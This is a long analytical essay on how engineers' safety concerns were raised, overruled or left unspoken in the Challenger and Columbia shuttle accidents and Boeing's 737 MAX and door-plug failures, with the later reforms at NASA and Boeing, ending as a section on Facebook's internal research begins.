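The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced how NASA and Thiokol responded when it did. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Thiokol later calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and showed in a laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone. NASA and Thiokol treated that margin of about five percent as a reason to keep flying. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work as a backup, and officials at headquarters waived the rule that required one.

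In spring 1985, a primary O-ring in one of the nozzle joints eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. The secondary O-ring also burned, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a "launch constraint", a formal status for problems serious enough to hold up a flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger.

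### From the memo to the telephone conference

On 31 July 1985, Boisjoly sent a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if a field joint behaved as the nozzle joint had, it would be "a jump ball" whether it held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) reproduces the memo. In an account on the Online Ethics Center's website, Boisjoly recalled that his boss stamped it "COMPANY PRIVATE" and that very few people saw it until he read it to the Commission.

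The memo led Thiokol to formally set up a team to work on the seals. But in October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the team "by every possible means". Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem. When a member of the Rogers Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

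In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Marshall's director of engineering wanted old entries closed. The chairman asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, and Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff then marked the problem closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake, so it did not come up as an open constraint in Challenger's readiness review.

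On 27 January forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and Boisjoly had inspected it afterwards. He later wrote in *Telecon Meeting* that the memory of that inspection drove him to act. At 8:45 that evening Thiokol's engineers and managers in Utah joined a conference call with NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida.

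Boisjoly described the grease he had found between the rings after the cold flight, blackened by gas that had blown past the primary. Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Witnesses remembered him asking whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April, and he later agreed he might have used some of those words.

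Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, its most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked up the table and sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, then stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly tried to persuade them with photographs of the soot and also failed. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. When the line reopened, one of the four, Joe Kilminster, read out reasons for launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

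Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with the NASA managers beside him. He told them that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program. They warned him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. They did not mention the O-rings, because Mulloy thought the issue belonged at his level and had been settled. The launch director, the head of the launch site, NASA's head of space flight and Aldrich all later told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that if they had known, they would not have launched.

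### Which flights belong on the chart

The engineers' case was weaker than it should have been, because the people on the teleconference compared damaged flights only with each other. The Rogers Commission counted seven flights with damage to a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. On a plot of those seven alone, damage seems to occur at any temperature. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had blown past an O-ring at 75°F. The plot looks very different once it includes the flights that came back undamaged.

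| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The boosters from one warm flight sank, so engineers had examined the joints from 23 flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with joint damage is about 0.4 percent (35 ways to choose four flights from seven, divided by 8,855 ways to choose four from 23).

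This overstates the case a little. Technicians had raised the pressure of a leak test on the field joints, and the higher pressure probably caused some of the damage by blowing holes in the protective putty. All four cold flights came after they settled on the highest pressure in early 1984. But among the 15 flights from then on, damage was still linked to temperature, occurring on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones. The same calculation for these flights gives 1.1 percent. Including the nozzle joints, which had a different design, makes the link with temperature less clear, because ten of the 19 warm flights that engineers could examine then had some kind of damage. A fair chart on 27 January would have given a strong warning, but not proof, about a launch at which the joints would be more than 20 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

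Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics, later blamed Thiokol's engineers for failing to display the information they had. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* responds that Tufte passed judgment without being sure of his facts. In any case, the engineers had more direct evidence than a chart from a 1985 bench test, in which Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes.

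### Suppression, or a habit of accepting damage

The Rogers Commission blamed managers, concluding that those at Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them to their superiors, and that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the earlier launches to Russian roulette because NASA kept flying on the grounds that it had got away with it the last time. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, acknowledges that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident ever since.

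Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger as a case of misconduct but rejected that view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She described how she changed her mind in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked three actions that the Commission had treated as rule violations and found that all three complied with NASA's rules. The Commission had taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman on the booster charts, also appeared on the charts for other parts of the shuttle because NASA's procedures required it.

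Vaughan found the same sequence launch after launch. Engineers saw damage and treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analysed it, found a margin and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew and came back, and the decision became a precedent for accepting the same damage, or slightly more, next time. This was the normalization of deviance, and Vaughan explained it by three things working together:

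- **The production of culture.** Each decision to accept damage strengthened a shared belief that the joint was safe enough.
- **The culture of production.** Tight budgets and schedules made compromises between cost and safety look normal to managers and engineers alike.
- **Structural secrecy.** Information shrank as it rose, so that a day of argument at the lowest review became two pages and ten minutes at the top one.

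Vaughan considers the launch a "mistake, not misconduct". Her best evidence is that the engineers who opposed the launch had themselves prepared the charts that described the damage on earlier flights as acceptable. They weren't habitually timid, since they had once secured a two-month launch delay. She also pointed out that 15 working engineers took part in the conference and that the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching.

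Some of Vaughan's corrections go too far. She argued that "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's memo was a routine category for ranking failures, which NASA's staff would have read without alarm. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which was not routine language. She accused the Commission of misreporting a 1977 memo in which the Marshall engineer Leon Ray called "no change" to the joint unacceptable, but the Commission's chapter on the joint's history quotes him correctly. When she sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

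Vaughan explains the years before the launch better than the Commission did. Thiokol's engineers measured the O-ring damage themselves and kept agreeing to fly, so nobody had to hide it from them. Her account is less convincing about the night before the launch, when the engineers stopped agreeing. Mulloy may have followed the reporting rules when he told Aldrich about the parachutes and not the O-rings, but he had just spent more than two hours on a dispute about whether the boosters would work. A rule that let him treat that dispute as closed was a poor one, and he could have told Aldrich about it anyway.

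### Who had to prove what

The engineers spoke up about the cold, but after Thiokol's managers overruled them, none of them told NASA on the open line that they still objected, even when a NASA manager asked for disagreement. Boisjoly testified that he had had his say and would never take away management's right to decide. Another engineer, in an interview transcript that Vaughan quotes, said he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, "but, you know, really I'm not of that grade structure". Their silence seems to have come less from fear than from the sense of inappropriateness that Detert and Edmondson described.

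No one on the call challenged a change in the standard of proof either. At an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was safe to fly. Lund told the Rogers Commission that this was reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Everyone agreed that the evidence was inconclusive, which would ordinarily have been enough to delay the launch. Under the reversed standard, the launch could go ahead, so Thiokol's managers could change their recommendation without learning much new about the joint.

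The engineers could never have met the reversed standard. As Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly, five of Challenger's joints did not fail, so a proof that all the joints would fail would have been wrong even for the flight that killed the crew.

Lund said he did not notice the reversal until several days later. Hardy had told Thiokol that he was appalled by its advice but would not launch against it. This resembles the first of Argyris's four steps, a message that contradicts itself. Thiokol's managers resolved the contradiction in private. They formally had a veto, but using it meant refusing NASA, a customer they depended on.

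### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

Neither man lost his job for objecting that night. Their troubles began when they talked to investigators. NASA had not told the Commission about the conference, but McDonald did, according to the Online Ethics Center. Boisjoly handed over his memo. His colleagues shunned him, according to Letters of Note, and he left the company. He never went back to building rockets, but in 1988 he received the American Association for the Advancement of Science's award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

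Thiokol stripped McDonald of much of his job. Members of Congress then threatened the company's future NASA contracts, and Thiokol put him in charge of redesigning the joint and kept him on for years. Both men had told the same investigators about the same events, and McDonald kept his career largely because politicians with power over his employer intervened, which few people who raise a doubt can count on.

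### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, and the boosters did not cause the next accident. Shortly after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Foam had been coming off the tank for almost 20 years, but the Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger* reports that this was the largest debris strike in the program's history. According to a NASA case study (2011), the specialists who reviewed the launch film had never seen such a large strike so late in the ascent. None of the 12 camera sites had a clear view of the damage, so the specialists wanted pictures of the wing in orbit.

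Rodney Rocha, a chief engineer in structural engineering at NASA's Johnson Space Center, also wanted images of Columbia in orbit. In an email quoted by CBS News, he reminded colleagues that NASA had obtained such help from spy telescopes or satellites in the early 1980s. His request went through the engineering department instead of the managers running the flight, who turned it down. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that this route led the managers to treat the request as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed. On 22 January Rocha drafted a reply calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He recalled the posters around the site that read "If it's not safe, say so", and added, "Yes, it's that serious," according to *Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (2003).

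Rocha never sent the draft. In PBS's *The Insider Who Knew*, he said that his finger hovered over the send key, and that a large organization has protocol and managers one should inform first. He had discussed the draft's contents with other engineers and managers, according to a handwritten note on it reported by Spaceflight Now. But the program's senior managers, who could have ordered the pictures, did not get the message in those words. The flight director told the crew in an email quoted by the Southeast Missourian that there was "absolutely no concern for entry" and that the strike was "not even worth mentioning", except that reporters might ask about it.

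Rocha told PBS that it was like offering to look out of the window to see whether someone needed an ambulance, and being told to finish an analysis first and then report whether to call one. The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers, as it had in 1986, when they lacked data that nobody had. It was worse in 2003 because Rocha had to show that the wing was damaged before anyone would let him check.

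The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that both shuttles were lost partly "because of the failure of NASA's organizational system". It found that managers had come to see foam strikes as routine "without sufficient engineering justification". An earlier generation of managers had come to see burned O-rings the same way. The safety staff whose job was to provide checks and balances did not speak up. In the Board's judgment, NASA had not removed the organizational causes of the first accident, and they contributed to the second.

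Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the chapter is less independent support for her theory than it seems. Still, the facts of the foam decisions fit the theory well, and she published it seven years before Columbia was lost.

Rocha, who did not send the email, was still an engineer at Johnson in 2011, when he wrote *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* about the flight. A younger engineer comparing him with Boisjoly could understandably conclude that Rocha would have lost his job if he had sent it, although his continued employment does not show that.

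### Technical authority and formal dissent

The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and have sole power to grant waivers. It did not think that urging people to speak up would be enough. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint, and Rocha could have taken his concerns to someone outside the program he was questioning.

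NASA adopted the idea in a modified form. Engineering, safety and medical staff now hold technical authority through lines of command that are separate from the project managers' and run up to the NASA administrator. NASA also wrote a procedure for formal dissent. A person who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it but record the disagreement, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take them together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator. This directly addresses the failure of 1986, because a manager cannot report a dispute as settled while the dissenter is still documenting an objection.

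An early test came in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for a flight of the shuttle Discovery because of the danger from foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, openly overruled them and gave his reasons, including that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. Scolese became acting head of NASA in 2009, so the objection evidently did not ruin his career. But he and O'Connor were among the most senior people in the agency, and objecting was part of their job, so their experience is weak evidence of what a structural engineer several levels down would risk by doing the same.

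The procedure also depends on somebody seeing a reason to dissent. During the years when Thiokol's engineers accepted each new instance of burn damage as within the margin, they would have had no dissent to file. An independent authority may handle this better if its staff keep asking why last year's anomaly is now considered normal, but they are engineers too and can grow used to the same damage. The Board expected the memory of Columbia to keep NASA careful for a while, but warned that the energy would "inevitably dissipate over time".

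## Boeing: the 737 MAX and the reforms that followed

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave authority over technical requirements to people outside the project managers' chain of command. At Boeing, by contrast, many of the people who assessed the MAX for the US government were Boeing employees. In 2016, one of these employees had raised within the company the fault behind both crashes.

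Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's language is harsh, but it cites Boeing's own emails and engineering documents for its main claims about the design. Hindsight is probably a bigger problem than partisanship, because the investigators knew which part had failed and went looking for earlier doubts about it. Any large aircraft program produces many doubts, most of which come to nothing, so an old warning does not by itself show that managers should have recognized its importance.

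### One sensor out of two

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high into the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots and could do so repeatedly.

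The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one. Suppose, hypothetically, that each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that relies on a single sensor will act on a false reading about that often. Software that compares two sensors, and switches itself off when they disagree, will act on a false reading only if both go wrong together. If the failures are independent, that happens about once in ten billion flights. However, pilots lose the software's help on about two flights in 100,000.

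The MAX also had an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The House Committee found that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing knew this and kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to the aircraft. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognized the problem and told them to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer. They did, and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power. He probably could not have named the cause, because Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The next crew therefore had no record of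 what had worked, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times during their flight. On the Ethiopian flight, a false reading set off MCAS four times.

The same fault brought down aircraft at two very different airlines, which suggests that the quality of the crews was not the main problem. Some commentators blamed the pilots and the airlines, and Lion Air did have a poor safety record. The European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and American pilots had praised Ethiopian's training. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, testified that manufacturers should not design aircraft with flaws that pilots must overcome.

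### What it would have cost to call MCAS new

Boeing was competing with the new Airbus A320neo and wanted to keep the MAX cheap and on schedule. One of its design objectives was "Level B" training, which meant that pilots who already flew the older 737 would not need simulator training. Boeing used this promise to sell the aircraft because airlines would save money on every pilot, but a powerful new flight-control function put the promise at risk.

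The House Committee cites an internal Boeing email from June 2013 that describes a plan to present MCAS as part of "speed trim", a function the 737 already had, to avoid tougher FAA certification requirements and effects on pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing later rejected a cockpit light for MCAS, and it did not classify the software as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn more attention from the regulator.

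All this made a narrow engineering question hard to raise. An engineer who wondered what MCAS would do with a false sensor reading would soon have to ask how the pilots would respond. If they needed practice, they needed a simulator, and that put Boeing's promise to its customers at risk. Engineers can see where such a question leads even if nobody forbids it. Argyris and Schön's manager talked about compilers to avoid a personal subject, but at Boeing the technical subject was itself awkward because it raised a commercial question.

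In 2016, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty sensor data. The committee found that his colleagues either dismissed his concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and that he did not pass them on to the FAA. Both problems later occurred in the two crashes. He may have believed the answers he got or thought that he had done his part by asking, so fear is not the only possible reason he went no further.

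Boeing's staff could presumably talk freely about air safety in general, but the safety claim that mattered was narrower. It was that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would recognize a malfunction and deal with it in time. Federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not give this result to the FAA or the airlines, and had no legal duty to do so. The committee also found that the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it, which resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

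Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee argued that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules were flawed. But that argument also weakens the claim that Boeing simply hid a known defect, because the rules allowed some of the decisions that look worst in hindsight, such as keeping the simulator result within the company.

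### Inspectors on the company's payroll

The FAA delegates some of the work of checking airliners. Congress first allowed this in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule change expanded delegation to whole organizations. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's report from February 2024, describes how delegation works at Boeing. The company's engineers prepare evidence that a design meets a regulation, and members of a special unit, who are also Boeing employees, judge it on the FAA's behalf. Unit members also witness tests and inspect aircraft, and an FAA team oversees them. Boeing has had this authority since 2009, and its unit has more than 1,000 members.

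Delegation makes sense because the people who work on an aircraft every day often understand it best. But while a unit member does the FAA's work, the law treats her as distinct from Boeing and requires her to act independently of it. She then returns to a job in which her salary, assignments and promotion depend on Boeing's managers. If she refuses an approval, she may delay a program her colleagues have worked on for years. Argyris would have recognized this as a mixed message, although Congress and the FAA have put both parts of it in writing.

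Going to the FAA directly did not always help. According to the House Committee, several career FAA officials documented cases in which the agency's technical experts judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and FAA managers sided with Boeing. A draft survey of the FAA's own aviation safety staff, from February 2020, suggests how this affected them:

| Belief among FAA staff who responded | Share |
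|---|---|
| Safety concerns or incidents will not be addressed | 49% |
| The FAA delegates too many certification activities to industry | 43% |
| Fear of retribution is one reason employees don't report safety issues | 34% |

As in the research on employee silence, people at the FAA both doubted that speaking up would achieve anything and feared the consequences, and the doubt was more common than the fear. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison. Still, a Boeing engineer with a concern would have had to take it to an office where nearly half of survey respondents expected nothing to happen. Four years later, FAA staff told the FAA panel about cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either.

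### What Boeing changed after the crashes

In 2019 Boeing's board set up a permanent safety committee and had all engineers report up to the chief engineer instead of to their business unit managers. The same year Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal where employees could confidentially report concerns about product safety, workplace safety, ethics or production quality. Boeing later promoted the portal to members of its certification unit as another way to report undue pressure. In 2021 it separated the unit's management from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave the unit's members an ombudsperson, a neutral third party to whom they could take concerns about their work.

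Congress had already ordered an outside review by a panel that included specialists from NASA and the FAA. The panel met from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, examined seven surveys by Boeing and its unions, and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. The panel believed Boeing had to demonstrate its commitment to safety, and concluded that the evidence did not match Boeing's descriptions of that commitment. The table lists some of the reforms alongside the panel's findings.

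| Reform | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Separate management for certifying staff | Some had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones |
| Training against interference with certifying staff | Managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and furlough rankings |
| A campaign called "Seek, Speak & Listen" | Boeing paid attention to speaking, but little or none to seeking or listening |
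| Product safety as a factor in executive bonuses | It made up about 4 percent of the annual award for 2022 |

The second row is the most relevant to the career risk of raising concerns. Unit members told the panel that after someone raised a concern about interference, managers sometimes treated them differently or changed their assignments without being asked. A unit member's company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. The panel found that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation. The accounts of particular incidents came from interviewees, and the panel did not publish an investigation of any of them, so they remain allegations. The structural finding doesn't depend on them, because supervisors have the power to retaliate whether or not they use it, and engineers know this.

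### Why employees avoided Speak Up

Boeing's governing document on safety management named Speak Up as a preferred way to report concerns. Employees told the FAA panel that they did not trust Speak Up reports to remain anonymous. They found the number of reporting systems confusing and preferred to talk to their managers instead of using any of them.

Employees had some reason for distrust. Managers who decided on an employee's evaluation, salary, promotion or discipline could also be assigned to investigate safety reports, including reports from their own part of the company. Some employees said this made them hesitate to report concerns. Removing the name from a report may not help much. If a mechanic reports a skipped inspection that only three people could have seen, a manager who knows the shift can probably guess who wrote it.

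Preferring to raise concerns with a manager can be a healthy sign, as it was in Edmondson's best hospital units. But the panel could not verify that Boeing tracked and resolved the concerns employees raised this way, and many never entered the company's safety system. If ten mechanics on different teams each mention the same problem to their own manager, each manager may see an isolated complaint. Like the nurse who reported a drug error and never heard back, employees who filed a formal report did not always learn what came of it.

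The panel recommended an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust, prompt feedback to people who report, and a record of concerns that employees raise informally. In Washington state, Boeing ran a confidential reporting program with the machinists' union and the FAA, and the panel wanted the company to extend it to all its sites. Such programs were already familiar elsewhere in aviation.

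The panel's evidence has gaps. Its methods were mostly qualitative, and it did not say what share of employees distrusted Speak Up. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of how well its new protections for certifying staff were working, but Boeing provided none.

Boeing said it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up, "but there is more work to do", according to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

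### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX at 14,830 feet, shortly after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a piece of fuselage that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. The aircraft landed safely, with eight minor injuries. The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), a report by the US air accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs how the aircraft left the factory without them.

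On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets beside the plug, which the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had to repair. On 6 September a Spirit mechanic and an inspector recorded that they had replaced the rivets, but a Boeing inspector noted that someone had "just painted over" them. Spirit later said that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. Boeing rejected the work again on 11 September. Meanwhile, the aircraft moved to the last position on the production line, and staff escalated the problem through two levels of management to director level.

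Replacing the rivets meant opening the plug and taking out the bolts. Boeing's procedure required a "removal record", which would have listed the reinstallation steps and required an inspection. On 17 September an entry in the factory's tracking system read, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." Someone opened the plug the next day without writing one. The door team's most experienced member, who believed he was the only person proficient with every type of 737 door, was on leave. On the evening of 19 September someone closed the plug when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph that an employee sent at about 6:39 p.m. shows no bolts in the three places visible. An inspector signed off the rivet job the next day by checking the paperwork, which did not mention the plug.

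Boeing's inspectors twice rejected poor work on the rivets and took the dispute to senior managers, but nobody seems to have mentioned the bolts. The people who exchanged the photograph were discussing how to refit the interior, and they may not have known what the plug should look like. It would be a stretch to call their silence a defensive routine when ignorance explains it just as well.

### Warnings that reached the company in time

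Other problems behind the accident were well known at Boeing. The company had lost many experienced workers after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic, and from 2022 it hired quickly, taking on many people with no manufacturing experience. An executive estimated that after the accident 25 or 30 percent of employees on the 737 program had more than ten years' experience, down from about 50 percent a decade earlier. Boeing's head of quality told the NTSB that by early 2023 experienced workers were reporting that the new hires needed more training. Some of these reports came through Speak Up, and Boeing began a formal assessment of the risk.

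Boeing had recorded problems with the removal procedure for even longer, at least ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing and the FAA dealt with 16 regulatory compliance issues involving the procedure, nine of which Boeing had disclosed voluntarily. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but the problems continued. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton, none of which referred to this procedure. Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals in June 2023. Neither this assessment nor the one on training was complete by September, when somebody removed the bolts.

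Speak Up therefore worked better in this case than the expert panel's findings would suggest. Workers used it, and executives knew what they had said. But no one had to slow the line or change who could work on a door while the company studied a report. A mechanic who complained about training in early 2023 and saw the same practices in September could reasonably have concluded that complaining was pointless, even though another office was carrying out an assessment.

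In 2009, when the FAA was first considering whether to require safety management systems, which are company-wide methods for finding and controlling hazards, Boeing told the agency that it expected the benefits for its own organization to be "small". In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing promised to adopt such a system. The system began operating in June 2021, but it had not fully reached the 737 production line by the time of the accident, and the NTSB called it "an immature program".

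### Silence after the accident

None of the Boeing and Spirit employees who gave statements or interviews to the NTSB said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. They may not have remembered one job among many four months later, but they also had reasons to be careful. One team leader from the door crew told investigators that he did not trust the anonymity of the reporting systems and felt exposed to reprisal as the company tried to find out who was involved. In June 2024 Boeing's head of quality told reporters that "we know the move crew closed the plug", referring to the workers who prepare aircraft to leave the factory. The NTSB had not authorized the briefing, and it cut off Boeing's access to new investigative information. At a hearing in August, the head of quality agreed that the interviews had not established who closed the plug. The NTSB observed that in a climate of fear,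 anyone who knew more would be unlikely to feel comfortable saying so.

In the interviews, most production staff said they were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, and nobody reported pressure to do work beyond their abilities. Few had ever used Speak Up or the company's other reporting programs. Some doubted that a report would achieve anything or worried that it would reflect badly on them, and one manager said he had some fear of reprisal. To get a broader picture, the NTSB planned to survey Boeing's employees from 1 October 2024. The machinists' union went on strike about two weeks before that date, and the NTSB eventually dropped the survey because the answers would no longer have described the factory as it was in September 2023. It concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture, including whether there was adverse pressure on the production line. Citing the door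 plug accident as proof that Boeing's workers were afraid to speak therefore goes beyond the investigators' findings. The NTSB attributed the accident to inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, with ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing cause.

### How Boeing answered

Boeing paused work at its major commercial aircraft sites for quality sessions that more than 70,000 employees attended. It rewrote the removal procedure and let only staff with extra training start a removal. New members of the door team now must perform each task ten times under supervision. Boeing also made Speak Up easier to use, although employees had complained to the expert panel about its anonymity as well as confusion over which system to use.

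A rule about moving aircraft may matter more than any of these changes. A 737 can no longer go to the next position on the line until workers have finished certain jobs, unless someone carries out a safety risk assessment and there is a plan to deal with the risk. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep going, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch it fell on the Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay. A mechanic with an unfinished job also doesn't have to be brave, because the aircraft stays where it is by default. The exception is the rule's weak point, since NASA also had a formal process for waivers and managers there used it for one flight after another.

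NTSB member Michael Graham counted at least 20 actions by Boeing and wrote that the company was clearly focused on improving its safety culture. But he doubted that Boeing's systems at the time would have caught such an error even if someone had written the removal record. The board's chairman, Jennifer Homendy, credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with many safety improvements but said that more needed to be done (OPB, 2025). Neither Graham nor Homendy had survey evidence on whether employees had become more willing to object. The board urged the FAA to appoint an independent panel that would examine Boeing's safety culture as a whole.

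Such a panel could examine employees' careers as well as their opinions. Boeing knows which members of its certification unit have refused approvals and what has since happened to their pay, assignments and furlough rankings. Comparing them with similar colleagues who approved everything would not settle whether refusing harmed their careers, since people who refuse approvals may differ in other ways. But it would supply the data that Argyris asked frightened subordinates to provide, without requiring any of them to speak up first.

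## Facebook: internal research on harm and what could be done with it

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, paid researchers to look for harm its products might be doing, whereas an engineer at Boeing who doubted a safety claim had to decide whether to raise it. Many Facebook employees could read the researchers' reports on the company's internal network. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on political misinformation, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. That September, The Wall Street Journal began publishing a series of articles based on them, called *The Facebook Files*. The documents help show whether a company can study a subject in detail and still keep it undiscussable among the people who make decisions.

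### Thirty points for an argument

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts in its News Feed by how much "meaningful social interaction" they were likely to produce. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he wanted to bring people closer to their friends and family. According to The Wall Street Journal, the formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, then adjusted the total for how well the people knew each other. Suppose a photograph of a new baby gets 200 likes, while an insulting post about a politician gets 20 likes, 20 angry faces and ten long arguments in the comments. Before the adjustment, the insulting post would score 420, more than twice the photograph's 200.

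Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and abuse were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had turned to attacking their opponents because attacks now reached more people. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 percent. The parties' complaints are weaker evidence than the reshare data, because a party has reason to blame someone else for the tone of its campaign.

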